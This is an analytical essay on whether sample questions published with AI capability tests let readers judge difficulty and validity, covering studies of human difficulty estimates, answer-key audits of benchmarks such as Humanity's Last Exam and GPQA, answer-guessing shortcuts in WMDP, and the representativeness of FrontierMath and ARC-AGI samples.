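People judge difficulty better when they can compare questions. Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, asked judges to rank maths questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, in groups of seven. The judges were reasonably successful, and those from different backgrounds did about equally well. Ranking doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Benton's weaker results also come from comparisons. But a reader with only one example has nothing to compare it with.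 A developer could help by printing a second question with a known human score, perhaps from a public test, so that readers can judge which looks harder.

### Hard for people, easy for models

Even a reader who can judge perfectly how hard a question is for people may misjudge how hard it is for AI models. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team behind WMDP) gave 21 language models questions from four sets of exams. One set had 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each already tried by more than 300 medical students. For 70% of the questions in the third that students found hardest, more than nine in ten models answered correctly.

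The ranking of exam questions by difficulty for the models had a correlation of only 0.13 with the ranking for students. This is partly because most of the exam was easy for the models, so difficulty varied little between questions. The correlation was 0.39 on SAT maths questions, which were harder for the models.

Questions that were easy for students but hard for models were very rare in all four sets. A reader who finds an exam question easy can therefore be fairly confident that a strong model will answer it correctly, but a reader who finds it hard can't conclude much. The pattern may not hold for longer practical tasks. In Meta's tests, Llama 4 Maverick failed eight of the 14 hacking challenges that human competitors had found easy.

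Some readers might ask an AI model how difficult an example is. In the same study, Li and colleagues showed models each question with its correct answer and asked how hard students would find it. The models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with actual difficulty. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.44, while GPT-5 reached 0.34 even though it was better at answering the questions.

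Li and colleagues also tested whether the models gave higher difficulty ratings to questions they got wrong. When one question a model had answered wrongly was compared with one it had answered correctly, the model had rated the first as harder about 56% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. They interpret this as a lack of self-knowledge, but they had asked the models to rate difficulty for students, so even a model that could predict its own errors perfectly might not have rated those questions as harder.

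More capable models may be especially likely to label a question easy. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort reading and writing questions from a college admissions test into easy, medium and hard. GPT-5.4 labelled 57% of the hard questions easy and only 5% hard, while the older GPT-4.1 labelled 43% of them hard in its best setting. Models released since the study may do better.

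Background information about the people taking a test may help in judging its difficulty. Kassab and colleagues gave five language models the same training material and student grades as their lecturers. The models' average estimates correlated at 0.55 with students' results, compared with 0.44 for the lecturers', and the two groups' overall averages were almost identical. This was one exam at one medical school, and neither group judged difficulty very well, but the result suggests that a model with good information about the test-takers can judge difficulty at least as well as a trained lecturer.

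Wang and colleagues argue that a question's difficulty depends on the ability of whoever is answering as well as on the text. When they mapped the questions by meaning, the easy, medium and hard ones were thoroughly mixed. Studying an example more closely may therefore not help a reader much in judging its difficulty without data on how people did.

### What people infer from one answer

STREAM says developers should publish a sample answer as well as a question. If the model wrote the answer, readers see the model succeed or fail on one question and may draw conclusions about the rest of the test.

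In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief about whether it can answer another. They call this the human generalization function. Participants in an online survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

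For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A model's correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, gave them no reason to think it could do arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues estimate that a wrong answer would change someone's belief about another question 46% of the time, compared with 32% for a right answer. Both figures are probably too high, because they oversampled pairs that were likely to change people's minds, but the difference still suggests that wrong answers influence people more than right ones.

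When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match. People then expected it to solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it failed. Vafa and colleagues also report that people were overconfident about the largest models when mistakes had serious consequences, but the evidence for this is weak. On the strictest setting, GPT-4 scored 0.379 for how well it matched people's expectations, only slightly below the much smaller Alpaca's 0.392. Both scores are based on 500 sampled pairs and a computer model's estimate of what people would believe.

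*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a related mistake. People expected an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Perhaps people start with a general impression of how capable AI is, and one more answer does little to change it. That would reconcile this finding with the other study, in which people learned little from a single answer.

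These studies are old by the standards of the field, and people have had much more experience with AI since. They also concern the general public, while many readers of model reports are specialists. Generalising from an example to the rest of its test should be more reasonable than generalising from sitcoms to arithmetic, because the example and the test share a subject. Still, if a developer prints one excellent answer, some readers may assume the model does equally well throughout. Also printing a typical wrong answer and the share of attempts that succeeded would make that less likely.

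### When part of the question is missing

None of these researchers redacted parts of the questions, so applying their findings to redacted examples takes some extrapolation. Readers of a redacted question have less information, so they probably won't judge its difficulty better than experts judge the difficulty of a complete one.

The likely size of readers' errors is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from short questions in school, college and medical exams. Judging a 600-word laboratory protocol might be harder because there are more places to go wrong, or easier because an expert can imagine carrying out each step. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, specialists greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the tasks, which suggests that judging such protocols isn't easy.

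These studies don't establish whether redaction makes questions look harder or easier. The redacted yeast question looked easier than it was because the black bars hid the clues that made it difficult. Redaction may also make a question look harder, if readers assume the bars hide something only a specialist would know. An experiment with harmless questions could settle this quite cheaply. Researchers would show the full versions to one group of experts and the redacted versions to another, then compare both groups' difficulty estimates with real scores.

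If the example is a harmless substitute, even a reader who judges its difficulty correctly may be wrong about the original's. The arithmetic problems, for example, became harder when researchers changed the numbers.

### The same question in another format

The yeast question requires a free-text diagnosis and a test to confirm it. Suppose a developer used the same laboratory story but asked only which of four things most likely stopped the growth: a lack of sugar, a lack of air, bacterial contamination or a lack of nitrogen. In the story, plenty of sugar is left, air doesn't help, and the students see no bacteria, so a careful reader who knows nothing about yeast could pick nitrogen by elimination. That reader wouldn't need to notice that none of the additions contains useful nitrogen, which is the hardest part of the original question.

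Reed and colleagues compare two sets of scores for the Virology Capabilities Test. When the models had to find every correct statement, o3's score fell from 59% to 44% and o1's fell from 59% to 35%. The format probably also explains most of this gap.

The answer format strongly affects a question's difficulty. On a question with five statements, a random guess is right 20% of the time if exactly one statement is correct. If one or more may be correct, there are 31 possible selections, and a random guess is right about 3% of the time. Partial knowledge also helps less. A solver who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get all five right on only 33% of questions, or all ten right on 11% of questions with ten statements.

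An example that leaves out the instruction to "select one" or "select all" hides much of the test's difficulty, even if it includes all the scientific content. Scores on Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy also fell sharply when several choices were correct, so the effect is not unique to virology.

Stating the format isn't always enough, because people and models may have taken different versions. OpenAI stated that o3 had chosen single answers, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method at the time. But the expert score of 22.1% comes from the harder version. A reader who compared it with o3's 59% would see a lead of 37 points, while o3's lead in the harder format was 22 points. Reed and colleagues faced the same problem when they added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they warn readers that the two formats differ.

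Open-ended questions are not necessarily the hardest. McCaslin and colleagues note that some test designers found "select all" questions harder, because a model that writes well can make up for limited knowledge in a free-text answer. They also cite evidence that scores on multiple-choice and open-ended tests may be only weakly related, so readers can't assume that a model's multiple-choice score would be somewhat lower in free text.

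### What to print beside an example

For readers to judge difficulty, a report needs at least a human score, a model score, a percentile, the answer format and the time allowed. For the yeast question, a developer could fit all this into a short note (the figures are invented):

> This question takes a free-text answer worth up to four points. Eight of ten professional brewers scored at least three points, as did two of ten biology students. Each person had 30 minutes and no internet access. The model, also without internet access, scored at least three points in 14 of 20 attempts. The question is harder than 62% of the test, judged by the brewers' average mark. We drew it at random from all 60 questions.

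Readers can use the human score to judge how hard the question is for a group they can picture. The developer should name the group and give its size, because eight successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Readers also need the model's score, because a question that most people get wrong may be easy for a model. They need the time limit because a question that few people can answer in ten minutes may be routine for someone with a day to look things up. For models, the closest equivalents are the number of attempts, the tools available and any limit on how long the model may reason.

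The percentile helps readers avoid treating the example's score as the test's average. On Benton's maths papers, someone who knew exactly how pupils did on one random question and assumed the whole paper was equally hard would typically have been wrong by about 22 points. With five random questions, the error would still have been about 10 points. If the developer has human scores for the whole test, it should also print the average.

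A developer that has redacted the question or replaced it with a harmless one should state in the note which version the people and the model answered. Scores on the original are the ones that help readers interpret the test, and publishing them reveals nothing about the hidden content.

A developer with no human scores could collect some for the example alone. Judging by Benton's results, the developer would learn more about the question's difficulty from five people who attempted it than from a panel of experts who only read it.

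## Can an example show whether a test measures what it claims to?

A test can be hard and still measure the wrong thing. A score on a biological test supports a claim about weapons only if the tasks resemble work an attacker would have to do, the answer keys are right, solvers need real knowledge to score well, and the questions together cover enough of the steps to making a weapon. Readers can often judge from one example whether a task resembles an attacker's work, but the other conditions depend on the whole set of questions.

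| Condition | What one full example shows | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks resemble steps in the threat | A good deal, if the other questions are similar | Several typical questions and a description of the threat |
| The answer keys are right | Whether one key is right | Expert review of many questions |
| Solvers can't use shortcuts | Whether one question looks easy to guess | Running models on every question with parts removed |
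| The test covers the whole path | Almost nothing | A list of topics and formats for the whole test |

### What Epoch AI could judge from published questions

In June 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies to see whether the results were good evidence that AI could help amateurs develop bioweapons. Ho and Berg found no statement from four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) about whether they had run such tests. Among the others, automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common benchmarks had public descriptions and sample questions, so Ho and Berg could compare the tasks with what an attacker would have to do.

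They thought many items in WMDP, the public set of questions close to dangerous knowledge, resembled a science quiz more than real work. They suggested this may be because WMDP's makers wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models, not to measure laboratory skill.

ProtocolQA's makers planted errors in published laboratory protocols and asked the solver to find them. Ho and Berg doubted that these errors resemble the ones people make in practice, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Suppose a question changes the temperature in a yeast-growing recipe from 25 °C to 52 °C. A solver who notices the change knows something about yeast, but a brewer with a stalled culture usually has the right recipe and needs to work out what went wrong in the flask.

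They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than either, because it targets practical know-how that would matter for making animal viruses.

Ho and Berg could say far less about undisclosed tests. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planned how to acquire bioweapons with or without help from Claude Opus 4. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement. Taken literally, that threshold would require people with the model to score 125%. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether this was possible, because Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. They accept that a rubric may be hazardous to publish, but it is hard to see how the range could be. One sentence about the scoring would have helped much more than a sample question.

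Ho and Berg concluded that they could do little more than trust the companies' accounts of these tests. They saw this as a problem because signs of danger can bring extra safety requirements, which may give a company an incentive to test or report too little.

Ho and Berg could criticise what the tests left out without seeing any questions. Some sceptics argue that the main obstacles to making a bioweapon are hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Multiple-choice questions and written planning exercises barely test either, whatever their content. Ho and Berg suspected that the sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on skill, but agreed that the tests didn't settle the matter. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that Anthropic had largely been right to add precautions because nobody could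 rule out the danger.

Ho and Berg offer the comparison with quiz questions as an opinion and don't say how many questions it fits. Ho is a generalist researcher and Berg was an economics student. They got comments from several specialists, but one was the first author of the paper on the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark they rated most highly. These limits are less serious because readers can check Ho and Berg's opinions of WMDP and ProtocolQA against the public questions.

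A more important limit is that people can't easily spot wrong answer keys by reading a few questions. Anthropic had described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated (so easy that it couldn't distinguish between the best models) when the top score was only 43.8%. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, because saturation at that score would imply that about half of the questions were unanswerable, which seemed implausible given SecureBio's careful review. That is a good argument about this test, but auditors have found error rates of around half in parts of other tests.

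### Audits of answer keys

MMLU is a general exam for AI models, covering 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues checked 100 questions from each subject by hand, first for clarity and then for the correctness of the answer key. They released the checked questions as a new dataset, MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. But in virology, the subject most relevant to biological weapons, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked, as Righetti had noted, so the overall rate is a poor guide to that subject.

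Experts answered one another's questions to check GPQA, the graduate-level science test, for errors. According to LabIndex, a website that compiles facts about AI benchmarks, they agreed with the answer key 65% of the time. The 74% that Righetti cited leaves out cases where an expert had clearly made a mistake. The remaining 26% is probably higher than the share of flawed questions, since some experts may have made mistakes without realising it.

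Developers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that passed stricter checks. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of these, or roughly 16 questions, may be invalid. But the top score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) is 95.45%, so the best model's answers differed from the key on only about nine questions. The key can't have many more than nine wrong answers unless the model gave some of the same wrong answers, perhaps because it had memorised them or made the same mistakes as the question writers. Some of the invalid questions may also be unclear but still possible to guess.

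The longest dispute about errors concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, with prizes of up to $5,000 each. Leading models tried every question before submission, and the organisers wanted only those that the models got wrong, though they allowed one model to succeed on multiple-choice questions in case it had guessed. Experts then reviewed the questions, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full.

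Keeping only the questions that models fail tends to concentrate errors in the answer key. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have the wrong key, and the models correctly answer 90% of the sound ones. The filter removes 855 sound questions and keeps 95. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, because a model that gives the right answer to one of them is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about a third. A company that discards every question its current model is marked as answering correctly could raise the error rate of a private test of dangerous abilities in the same way.

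In 2025 FutureHouse, the organisation behind ProtocolQA, used AI analysis and human review to audit the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It estimated that 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers directly conflicted with published research, and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

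The exam's makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, a method they say is close to FutureHouse's. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. The makers also say that some answers come from the contributors' own experiments, which outsiders may not find in the literature, and that some questions ask only for the best of the options offered.

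These are reasonable objections to the 29%, but 18% is still almost one answer in five. The makers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam, after two audits of 200 questions each and further corrections in between. They also plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and worked solution, AI models attempted the questions repeatedly, and in-house experts made the final decisions. If a question looked fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections. 668 questions passed unchanged, 1,143 were corrected, and 689 remained uncertain. The 73% of questions that were corrected or left uncertain weren't all wrong, because some corrections affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards a model's score, and many of the uncertain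 questions may be sound.

The corrections raised the scores of the seven models in the main results by about 8 to 12 percentage points. On questions whose text or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.44% to 52.48%. Some of this gain may be due to the method, since the experts may have accepted corrections more readily when they agreed with the models' answers. The models' ranking on the full exam stayed the same, except that a tie was broken.

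The errors therefore mattered little for ranking models but considerably for judging how capable each one was. A safety threshold usually concerns a model's absolute ability. If the answer key for a test of dangerous knowledge contains many errors, a capable model can score below the threshold because the grader marks its correct answers wrong.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports even higher error rates. It examines 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 98 of which the grader had marked as failures. It traces 86 of these failures to errors in the benchmark and four to the grader, leaving only eight mistakes by the model. It also finds errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a newer, expert-written set on the physics of solids and liquids; 29 were repaired and one was dropped. If the paper checked only the apparent failures in the larger set, it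 would have missed any question on which the model and the answer key gave the same wrong answer.

Experts can sometimes find a test's bad questions without reading all of it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that uses many models' answers to pick out 50 suspicious questions for an expert to review. For example, if models that do well on the rest of a test tend to fail one question, its answer key may be wrong. With this method, an expert found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed. But the method needs many models' results on the whole test, so a reader with one example can't use it.

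### Shortcuts in WMDP

Even a question with a correct answer key can be a poor test if solvers can guess the answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data after removing text about potentially dangerous biology. To find out whether the removal had worked, they needed to know how much scores on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions reflect knowledge rather than good guessing.

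Three other models received only the four answer options for each WMDP question, without the question itself. Random guessing would score 25%, but the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the right option on 405 questions, or 31.81% of the set. One of the three had a reported training cutoff before WMDP's release, so memorised answers probably don't explain its score.

One problem is that the right answer is often the longest. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest option scored 46%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a similar score, 42%, and says that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear.

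The effect on scores is large. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, answered 72.43% of all biology questions correctly, but 89.14% of the 405 guessable ones and 64.63% of the rest. It scored 46.28% on a version that never showed the options side by side. Lost shortcuts don't explain all of that drop, because comparing options can also help a solver who knows some of the biology.

Similarly, a model can sometimes answer a sound question from the options alone. One of the 405 questions asks what a viral enzyme does, and only one of its options describes something the enzyme really does. Someone who knew virology could pick that option without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) proposes a way to separate such cases from bad questions. Models try to answer from the options alone, and a model also tries to reconstruct the missing question. The method counts a question as having a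 shortcut only if the models answer correctly and the reconstruction doesn't match the real question. O'Brien and colleagues counted every question that all three models got right, so their figure of 31.81% may overstate the problem.

Readers would struggle to discover such a pattern from a few examples. In a test without the pattern, the longest of four options is right about a quarter of the time, so seeing it once is weak evidence. A reader shown five random questions from WMDP would have a 43% chance of seeing at least three in which the longest option was right. The chance would be 10% in a test without the pattern, so even a reader who noticed would have only grounds for suspicion.

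### How likely a few examples are to expose a flaw

The audits give a rough idea of how many questions may be flawed, and from that one can calculate how often a reader of a few examples would find out. Suppose a share *d* of a test's questions has a flaw, and a reader who sees a flawed question notices the problem with probability *v*. One random example then exposes a flaw with probability *dv*. The chance that *n* examples expose none is (1 − *dv*)^*n*, so the chance that they expose at least one is:

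> *P*(at least one exposed flaw) = 1 − (1 − *dv*)^*n*

FutureHouse's figure gives *d* = 0.29. If the developer prints five full questions and the reader never misses a flaw (*v* = 1), the chance that the reader notices at least one flawed question is 1 − 0.71^5, or 82%. If the developer redacts the questions and the reader notices only three flaws in ten (*v* = 0.3), the chance falls to 1 − 0.913^5, or 37%. The table gives the results for other error rates.

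| Share of flawed questions | One full example | Five full examples | Five redacted examples, if *v* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (estimate for GPQA Diamond) | 8% | 34% | 11% |
| 18% (makers' review of Humanity's Last Exam) | 18% | 63% | 24% |
| 29% (FutureHouse's audit) | 29% | 82% | 37% |
| 57% (MMLU virology) | 57% | 99% | 61% |

At FutureHouse's rate, a developer would have to print nine full questions to give a perfect reader a 95% chance of finding a flaw. With redacted questions and a *v* of 0.3, it would take 33, which is more than half of a 60-question test.

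Finding no flaw in the examples is weak evidence that a test is sound. If 45% of the questions were flawed, a reader who catches every flaw would still find none in five examples about 5% of the time. With five redacted examples and a *v* of 0.3, the reader would find none 17% of the time even if every question on the test were flawed.

The formula assumes that the developer draws the examples at random and that the reader is equally likely to notice every flaw. A developer would probably check an example before printing it, so published examples may have fewer flaws than the rest. A *v* of 1 is optimistic even with a full question, because experts who reviewed Humanity's Last Exam sometimes missed evidence that a colleague knew about.

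Reviewers also objected to sound answers. Judging by the drop from 25% to 18% in the makers' review, more than a quarter of the questions a single reviewer objected to were acceptable. So if one biologist criticises a published example, the test's developer may have a good reply.

The value of 0.3 for redacted questions is an assumption, and the real value probably depends on what the developer hides. Zhai and colleagues separately reviewed the questions and answers of items that had failed their first round of checks. In biology and medicine, more than 92% of the questions were valid, but 38.2% of the answers were wrong. Hiding the answer is often the safest way to redact an item, but in biology it may also prevent readers from finding most of the errors.

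Redaction could also hide a mistake like the missing manganese in the sauerkraut item. A specialist could spot it in the full item, but nobody could if the editor had blacked out the organism and the list of additions.

Researchers could measure *v* with harmless questions. HLE-Verified documents many errors, so researchers could mix some of its flawed questions with sound ones and redact them all as a developer would. One group of experts would look for errors in the full versions and another in the redacted ones. The share of flaws each group found would give *v* for that kind of redaction, and the researchers could also count how often the experts objected to sound questions. The result would depend on the subject and the experts, but it would be much better than a guess.

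### When one example is enough

If a developer says a test measures expert research ability but prints a question that plainly doesn't, readers have good reason to doubt the description, even without knowing how many questions are flawed. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected, as any chemist who saw the question could have, that this was trivia, not research, and that oganesson may be neither a gas nor noble.

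How much a reader can learn about the rest of a test from such an example depends on how its makers wrote the other questions. Every ProtocolQA question contains a planted error, so Ho and Berg's criticism applies to all of them, and a reader could have made it after seeing just one. Humanity's Last Exam has hundreds of authors, so a reader can learn little about the other authors' questions from one piece of trivia. If a developer has stated that an example is representative, as STREAM recommends, the developer can't easily dismiss it as an exception if it turns out to be bad.

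A good example doesn't confirm that a test measures what its developer claims, because other questions may have wrong answer keys or allow shortcuts, and the test may leave out topics it should cover. An example that doesn't match the threat also proves little if it is a harmless substitute, because the hidden questions may match it better.

Redacting an example hinders the search for errors more than it hinders judging whether the test measures what it claims to, because a developer can usually leave the nature of the task visible. STREAM's example question mentions a high-containment laboratory, which is enough to show that the task doesn't fit a small group with little money.

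## How often have published examples misrepresented the test behind them?

Nobody knows how often sanitized examples mislead readers, because no published study appears to have compared them with the hidden dangerous questions they stand for. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on safe stand-in tasks doesn't always predict real-world outcomes. They propose a way to study the problem but don't measure it. The closest evidence is that two models each scored similarly on WMDP's public and withheld biology questions, but that comparison involved more than a thousand complete public questions, while a model report might contain a single altered one.

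Ordinary tests offer more evidence. Some makers of mathematics and puzzle tests publish only part of the test, and later scores or descriptions have shown how well that part matched the rest.

### FrontierMath and the Fields medallists

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) wrote in *FrontierMath* that a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, and that none of six leading models had solved more than 2% of the problems. They released five sample problems with solutions. The announcement calls the samples representative but doesn't say how hard they are compared with the rest of the set.

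It also quotes two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Terence Tao called the problems "extremely challenging". He expected that in the near term, solving them would take an expert in the area, or perhaps a graduate student in a related field with help from AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers said that the problems he looked at were mostly outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. He said they seemed to be at a different level from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils.

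Both men had reviewed some of the "research-level problems in the benchmark". The announcement states this just before the quotations, but it doesn't say what share of the test those problems made up. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives the shares for two later versions:

| Tier | Approximate level | Version of late November 2024 | Version of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
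| 1 | Undergraduate | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | Graduate | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | Research | 25% | 40% |

The medallists may well have been right about the problems they saw, but their remarks did not apply to three-quarters of the November version of the test.

The meaning of "research-level" has also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that suit an advanced graduate student. It reserves "research-level" for Tier 4, a set of exceptionally difficult problems that Epoch AI added later. By that standard, perhaps none of the original problems were research-level.

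### What the sample problems told readers

OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath. David Matolcsi, a former silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), writes in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (March 2025) that the score alarmed him. Elliot Glazer, the test's lead mathematician, told him that he expected o3 to win an IMO gold medal easily. A related model, o3-mini, later scored 32% with the help of a coding tool. But when Matolcsi tried o3-mini on school competition problems that require proofs, it did somewhat worse than he had done in ninth grade.

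He mainly blames the answer format. Every FrontierMath problem has to end in a number or some other expression that a computer can check, and he has found creative problems of that kind surprisingly hard to write. Elicitation also played a part. Glazer replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could, and Epoch AI's own run of o3-mini scored only 11%.

Better samples might not have prevented this mistake, since Glazer had led the writing of the test and still expected too much. The samples were supposed to let mathematicians get a feel for the problems and then tell everyone else how impressive a given score was. But Matolcsi found he couldn't do this, because most of the samples required specialist knowledge that he lacked.

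Matolcsi noticed that the first sample contained a formula that made no sense. He found the error in five minutes, but apparently nobody had reported it in the four months since publication. The problem's author thanked him for the correction but thought "non-sense" was too strong for the problem as a whole, since models seemed to have understood the intended meaning. Matolcsi concluded that few mathematicians could have studied the samples closely enough to judge the test.

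Epoch AI corrected another public problem in January 2026. Several models had been answering the misstated version correctly. The same note in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the public problems as "just for illustrative purposes", a weaker claim than "representative".

The hidden problems had more errors than the announcement suggested. Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated from second reviews that about 5% of the problems needed correction. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revised test that addressed errors in 42% of them, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

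Models have improved greatly since the announcement. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that the best score on a single run of the first three tiers was 29% in October 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 50% on those tiers and 38% on Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% on Tier 4, so even the hardest part of the test no longer separates the best models. The medallists' remarks were a reasonable guide to how hard some of the problems were for people, but they gave readers little idea of how soon a model would solve nearly all of them.

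### A subset that matched by luck

Epoch AI also ran a competition at MIT to measure how well people do on FrontierMath. About 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts formed eight teams, and each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. The average team solved 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the same problems and 19% of the full test, so the 23 problems look like a good sample of it.

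The competition's problems weren't representative of the full test. The organisers had picked problems that suited the participants' knowledge, and 70% were research-level problems from Tier 3, compared with 40% in the full test. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full test's mix of tiers, o4-mini's expected score rose to about 37%, nearly twice its actual score on that test. Epoch AI suspects that the competition's lower-tier problems were easy even for those tiers, which roughly offset the difficulty added by the extra Tier 3 problems.

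Chance probably contributed too. Only three of the 23 problems came from Tier 2, which makes up 40% of the full test, so each counted for about 13 points in the reweighted score. One lucky answer would account for most of the 18-point error.

A developer that labels its example "moderate" could mislead readers in the same way, because the example may be much easier than other moderate questions.

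Even groups of 20 or more problems from one test can give very different scores. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems in the old version, and only Epoch AI has the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the other 20, the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped OpenAI's models. On the lower tiers, the model did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, solving 52% of them and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. With groups this small, even a 30-point gap could be chance, so a handful of examples could easily give a misleading score.

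### ARC-AGI before and after calibration

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI. In the first version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) lists 400 public evaluation tasks, 100 semi-private tasks and 100 fully private tasks. The organisers expose the semi-private tasks only to commercial models through their online services.

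The organisers meant all three sets to be equally hard. In 2024 they ran five systems on both the public and the semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives the results:

| System | Public | Semi-private | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's method, in which GPT-4o writes programs | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| icecuber, winner of the 2020 competition | 39% | 17% | 22 |
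| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

ARC Prize concluded that the public set appeared to be easier. It suggested four possible reasons: the small number of tasks, contamination, solutions fitted too closely to the public tasks, and a real difference in difficulty, since the public set came first and nobody had calibrated the two sets.

On 100 tasks, chance can move a score by up to ten points either way. That could explain the smaller gaps, but probably not icecuber's 22 points. Contamination could also have helped the language models, because their training data included code from GitHub, where the public solutions are. It probably doesn't explain icecuber's gap, because icecuber searches for short programs and didn't learn from web text, though its developer could still have tuned it to the public tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports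 that the winning entry of 2020 scored 20% on the fully private set, close to its 17% on the semi-private one, so the drop wasn't specific to one hidden set.

Greenblatt's result, however, suggests that the public tasks weren't much easier than the semi-private ones, because his method didn't lose points on the semi-private tasks. It's unclear from the scores how much of the gap came from difficulty and how much from tuning.

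The human results also don't show which set was harder. Two people had tried the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. In a separate study, ten online workers tried each public evaluation task, and for 99% of the tasks, at least one of the ten succeeded. These results show only that people could solve almost all the tasks in both sets.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 after measuring the difficulty of its tasks in controlled tests with more than 400 people. It included a task in the two hidden sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. It used these results, along with tests on AI systems, to make the public, semi-private and private sets statistically similar. It expects the scores of a system that hasn't been overfitted to differ by less than one percentage point between sets.

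A later result in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) is consistent with this. Its solver scored 76.1% on the public set, which the developer had used for tuning, and 72.9% on the semi-private set. The three-point gap might reflect slight overfitting or chance. A score on 120 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points, so a single solver's results can't confirm a promised gap of less than one point.

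With ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, the organisers stopped trying to match the public and private sets. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the public games are intentionally easier for both people and AI, and emphasise clarity and fun. The private games are much harder and deliberately use a wider range of mechanics, with limited overlap. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* counts 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and notes ARC Prize's warning that public scores are not a valid measure of progress.

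These examples are unrepresentative by design, but a reader who has seen the warning shouldn't be misled. Even the easy games vary a good deal in difficulty. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried one public game finished it, while only six of twelve finished another.

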